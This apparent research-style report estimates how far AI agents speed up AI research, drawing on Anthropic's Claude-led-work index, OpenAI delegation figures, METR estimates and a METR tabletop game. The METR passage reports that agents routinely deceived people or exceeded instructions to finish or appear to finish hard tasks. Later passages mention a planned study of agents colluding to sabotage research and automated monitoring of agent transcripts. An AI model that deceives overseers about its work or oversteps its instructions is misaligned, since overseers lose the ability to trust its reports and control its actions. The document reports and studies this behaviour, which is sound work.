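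Greenblatt's threshold is higher because he is asking about all AI progress. He thinks about two thirds of progress comes from better algorithms, which this research produces, and one third from using more compute for training, which faster staff don't affect. Research therefore has to become 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. That takes a labor gain of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3x. By the same calculation, a 2.83x labor gain speeds up overall progress only about 1.5x. Greenblatt believes a similar model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, would require around 8x.

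Greenblatt considers labor exponents as high as 0.7 and as low as 0.3 somewhat plausible, and the answer changes a lot between them.

| Exponent on labor | Research speed with 2.83x labor | Labor gain needed to double research speed | Labor gain needed to double all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.07x | 2.7x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 1.77x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.3 | 1.37x | 10x | 21x |

Anthropic's requirement is higher still, at about 40x, because it thought the 4x its staff reported would have to increase tenfold. If training compute makes no separate contribution, that implies a labor exponent of only about 0.19.

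Anthropic hasn't published the calculation, but it gives two reasons why extra labor might speed up research so little. Promising ideas need large tests before anyone can rely on them, which takes compute. Research also gets harder as the easier discoveries run out, so sustaining a faster pace takes more and more effort. Greenblatt deliberately leaves out this second effect and considers only the immediate change in speed. An estimate of what would sustain a doubling should therefore be higher than his, though it isn't clear that this effect could account for the whole gap between 5.3x and 40x.

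The 40x is also based on a poll answer, not on serial labor acceleration, which Greenblatt put at only about 1.55x when staff reported 4x. If the ratio between the logarithms of the two figures stayed the same, a poll answer of 40x would correspond to a serial labor acceleration of about 3.2x, close to Kwa's 3.5x. This is speculative, but the disagreement could be mostly about what the poll measured.

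None of these conversions applies to a single senior researcher. Multiplying her labor by 1.68 would make research about 1.33 times as fast only if everyone else's labor rose by the same factor. The formulas also treat all labor alike, but if her judgment determines which experiments the whole team runs, a small improvement in it could matter more than a large increase in the code she writes.

The pace of research also depends on more than AI labor. Kwa notes that compute is roughly tripling every year, which by itself would make research about 1.6 times as fast. If compute grew eightfold over two years while the labor gain reached 3.5x, research would be about five times as fast as without either. Anthropic's threshold would only just have been reached, because it counts only the acceleration that comes from AI.

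## Research handed to agents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of the evidence for the expertise gradient comes from studies of people who used AI as an assistant and did much of the work themselves. By autumn 2026, staff at frontier labs were handing whole tasks to agents. A researcher who does this spends her time describing the task, helping the agent when it gets stuck and checking the result, so her speed at doing the work by hand affects the speedup differently.

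### Time ratios for delegated tasks

Suppose she delegates a task and, if the agent fails, does it by hand after all. Her average time ratio is then:

time ratio = hours of attention / hours by hand + failure rate

Attention covers briefing, helping and checking. The formula ignores the agent's running time because she can do something else meanwhile.

Suppose a specialist can do a task by hand in two hours and a newcomer in eight. Delegating it to an agent takes half an hour of the specialist's attention, or an hour and a half of the newcomer's. If the agent fails one time in five, the specialist's ratio is 0.45 and the newcomer's is 0.39. The ratios were 0.83 and 0.33 in the earlier example of a maintainer and a newcomer fixing a bug, so delegation removes most of the difference between the two in this example.

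Delegation can also reverse the gradient. If the specialist's better instructions cut the failure rate to one in ten, the specialist's ratio falls to 0.35. If the newcomer overlooks a mistake in one task out of twenty, and each mistake takes ten hours to track down, the newcomer's ratio rises to 0.45. These numbers are invented, but they show that the gradient doesn't necessarily hold for delegated work. The gain for senior staff depends on how much of their work they can delegate, how often the agent fails and how much attention it needs.

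### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale it uses, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

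Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to AL4 and somewhat overstates the AI's role, since a person still sets the task and supervises it. None of the work reached AL5, which would require an AI system to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution on its own.

News reports also gave a figure of more than 90%, which Mint explains is the share of work that Claude either collaborated on or led. Claude therefore led 26% and collaborated on roughly another 65%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes the figure as the share on which AI collaborated with people, but it must include the 26%, because the two would otherwise add up to more than 100%.

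Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. A Claude model may overrate Claude's contribution, and written records can miss conversations in which a researcher told a colleague what to try. If the same bias affected both months, the increase between them would be more reliable than either month's figure. A rise from under 1% to 26% is hard to explain by bias alone, but researchers may also have started writing down more of what their agents do.

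The index is an average, so Claude's share could also differ greatly between infrastructure work and research direction. If engineering made up 70% of the total and Claude led 37% of it, the index would reach 26% even if Claude led no decisions about direction. A senior researcher who mostly makes such decisions might then delegate very little.

The 26% also doesn't translate directly into a speedup. Suppose AL4 tasks take a tenth of the time they would take without AI, AL3 tasks take half, and the remaining 10% of the work takes as long as before. If the shares are measured in the hours the work would take without AI, the speed uplift is 2.24x. It would be 1.82x if the work Claude leads were still at AL3. In this example, the jump in the index adds only 23% to people's speed, because most of their time goes to work that Claude doesn't lead.

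### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. These tasks are much of what distinguishes senior researchers from junior ones. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and according to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions.

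In January, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used agents modestly. By mid-August, the median member used over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and someone at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 worth. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour people worked. These figures include managers and people who build infrastructure, and OpenAI doesn't separate senior staff from the rest.

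OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing, while technical help and monitoring of training runs also increased noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small share. This fits the division between carrying out experiments and judging them, but the amount of text is a poor measure of how much an agent contributed to planning. A one-paragraph suggestion that changes a month of work may count for far less than a routine data pipeline with thousands of lines of code.

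Technical support at OpenAI provides some evidence on familiarity. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team now spends that time improving its systems instead. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

This decline in questions is what we would expect from the newcomer argument, because a researcher with a broken experiment is often new to the infrastructure it runs on. It is still a little surprising, since in-house systems with undocumented quirks should be hard for AI. OpenAI's agents may be able to learn enough from the code and error logs to solve the usual problems. Better infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions, so we can't tell from the decline how much the agents contributed. But if agents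 caused much of it, they saved time for specialists as well as for the people asking.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each agent task would take a person and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

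Delegation can still save time when the researcher has to intervene. If a six-hour task takes her 15 minutes to describe, 40 minutes to check and two interventions of ten minutes each, she spends an hour and a quarter on it. Her ratio is 0.21 if the agent succeeds, and about 0.41 on average if it fails one time in five. But the interruptions may disrupt her work for longer than the 20 minutes they take, especially if she is supervising several agents or thinking about something else.

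OpenAI's success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include much of the open-ended work on which agents do worst. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on access to internal models and information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and finds a similar divide. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment. On hard tasks, they also routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to have finished. Researchers therefore can't rely on an agent's account of what it did, and they will need longer to check its work.

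### Whether Anthropic's research has sped up

This delegation might barely speed up research if most of the delegated work has little value. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but also that its computing power had grown. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than its measures of activity do.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk assessment that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5x or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

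In November, METR published an outside estimate after studying Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewing employees. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3x to 3x, according to thezvi's summary. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Unreleased models may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's earlier figures, since thezvi reports that adding recent internal models raised an estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

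The finding deserves weight partly because METR had access that few outsiders get and because, according to thezvi, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. But Anthropic redacted much of the report. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

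Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's estimate is about models' ability to do "well specified tasks". Agents also help researchers most on these tasks, so progress on less well-specified work may have been slower.

Overall progress can double without researchers becoming twice as productive. If AI caused half of the added speed, it raised the pace of progress by a factor of 1.5. In Greenblatt's rough model, that would require a 1.75x research speedup and about 2.8x serial labor acceleration. At the low end of METR's interval, the same calculation gives about 1.45x. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x for April 2026 is near that low end, but models improved between April and November, so he may have been right at the time.

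None of this required full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially while people still did part of it. The 2.8x figure is for the whole company, so a senior researcher's own output could have risen by much less or much more.

### METR's simulation of 200-hour agents

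Agents that can do much longer tasks don't exist yet, so Kwa (2026) used a two-hour tabletop game at METR to explore how they would change the work of experienced people. One manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities, but imagined having agents with a time horizon of 200 hours. Such an agent would succeed half the time on well-specified tasks that take a person 200 hours, and 80% of the time on 40-hour tasks. The best models of February 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR expected 200-hour agents within 12 to 18 months.

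The players took four turns, each representing half a working day. In each turn they held a five-minute meeting, then spent ten minutes filling in a spreadsheet with what they and their agents did every hour. Kwa, as gamemaster, decided how well the agents did on tasks that were harder to verify. The agents wrote as well as a new METR employee, provided they had the context.

Most players estimated that they had done one to two weeks of work in the two simulated days, which is three to five times as much as they could have done with the tools of February 2026. The gain would be larger compared with working without any AI.

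Kwa plays down this number because the players may have been too optimistic about what they would finish. They also made up both the work and its results, so the game couldn't produce a bug that nobody had thought of. If the lower estimate is right, a horizon about 17 times as long made people three times as fast, so each doubling of the horizon would add around 31% to their speed. At 5x, each doubling would add about 48%. Either way, people's speed would grow far more slowly than the length of the tasks agents can do.

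The game is more useful for showing how the players spent their time. Agents could implement an idea as soon as someone thought of it, so the players no longer had days to develop one. They spent their time understanding results or checking work. One player, Nate Rush, found on the second day that understanding what his colleagues' agents had built kept him fully occupied.

The agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work overnight, but only on suitable tasks such as improving a well-defined metric. The players also had less reason to pick only their best idea when they could try their top three at once, although the extra projects were harder to keep organised. Trying more ideas is likely to raise speed uplift more than value uplift, because the third-best idea is usually worth less than the best.

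Kwa then outlined a future METR project to study whether several AI agents can work together to sabotage research. The project would take about 42 days, but agents would work for only about eight hours, not counting the test runs. The rest would go to experiments, human work and review. Agents that worked instantly would shorten the project by less than 1%.

Some of those delays are specific to an outside organisation, including the ten-day wait for access to an unreleased model and the fourteen days its developer takes to review the findings. A frontier lab could avoid both, but it has its own slow steps, mainly large training runs, and it needs senior people to decide what to run next.

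### Senior time as the limit

One view is that the steps left to senior staff, choosing and reviewing work, will keep their gain from delegation modest. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If choosing and reviewing work fill half of a senior researcher's week and agents can't help with either, she can do her old mix of tasks at most twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic sees its code review bottleneck as a textbook case of the law.

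This can get worse when colleagues delegate work to agents. Suppose a senior researcher spends 30 hours a week on her own research and ten reviewing the work of four colleagues. If agents double what each colleague produces and she reviews it as carefully as before, reviewing takes 20 hours. AI would then have to make her own work 1.5 times as fast to keep her research output unchanged. If it did, and all five had previously produced equally valuable research, the team's output would rise 1.8-fold. A study of her own research would find no gain from AI, even though her reviewing helped make the team's gain possible.

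The other view is that expertise becomes more valuable because one experienced person can direct many agents. Tom Cunningham, another player in METR's game, compared his role to that of a principal investigator, who runs a research lab and mostly reviews other people's work. He thought junior people, who know the field less well, would struggle to contribute, and headed that observation "Only the senior survive". On this view, the same familiarity that limited experts' gains from AI assistants helps them give agents good instructions and notice bad results.

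In both views, senior people's attention becomes scarce and therefore valuable. The views differ on how much work an hour of that attention can cover. At OpenAI in August, people worked about 19 minutes, including time spent on other things, for every hour that an agent ran. According to The Decoder, one future Anthropic describes has companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each hour's worth of work would get 36 seconds of human attention at the lower figure and less than four seconds at the higher one. No one can review research properly at that rate, so agents would have to do nearly all of the checking.

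Automated systems already do much of the checking for safety. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that over 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. Mint adds that an automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week for further automated review, and that people looked at about 50. But these monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so someone still has to notice when a safe experiment is too poorly designed to answer its question.

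Kwa expects agents to help by producing evidence that their work meets the specification, such as tests or notes showing where the code implements each line of a design. That would save a senior engineer time on review, but she would still have to judge whether the specification was worth carrying out. Cunningham suggests that agents could also predict reviewers' comments or an experiment's result, so that people can improve a draft before asking for feedback. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested mostly responded to AI reviewers' criticism by adding caveats. A senior researcher could have acted on that criticism, so predicted feedback may be more useful to her than to an agent working alone.

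People could also avoid waiting by starting long experiments before they know whether they need them. That would suit a group with spare computing power, but at a frontier lab experiments queue for chips, so each speculative run delays another, and someone with good judgment has to decide which should go first.
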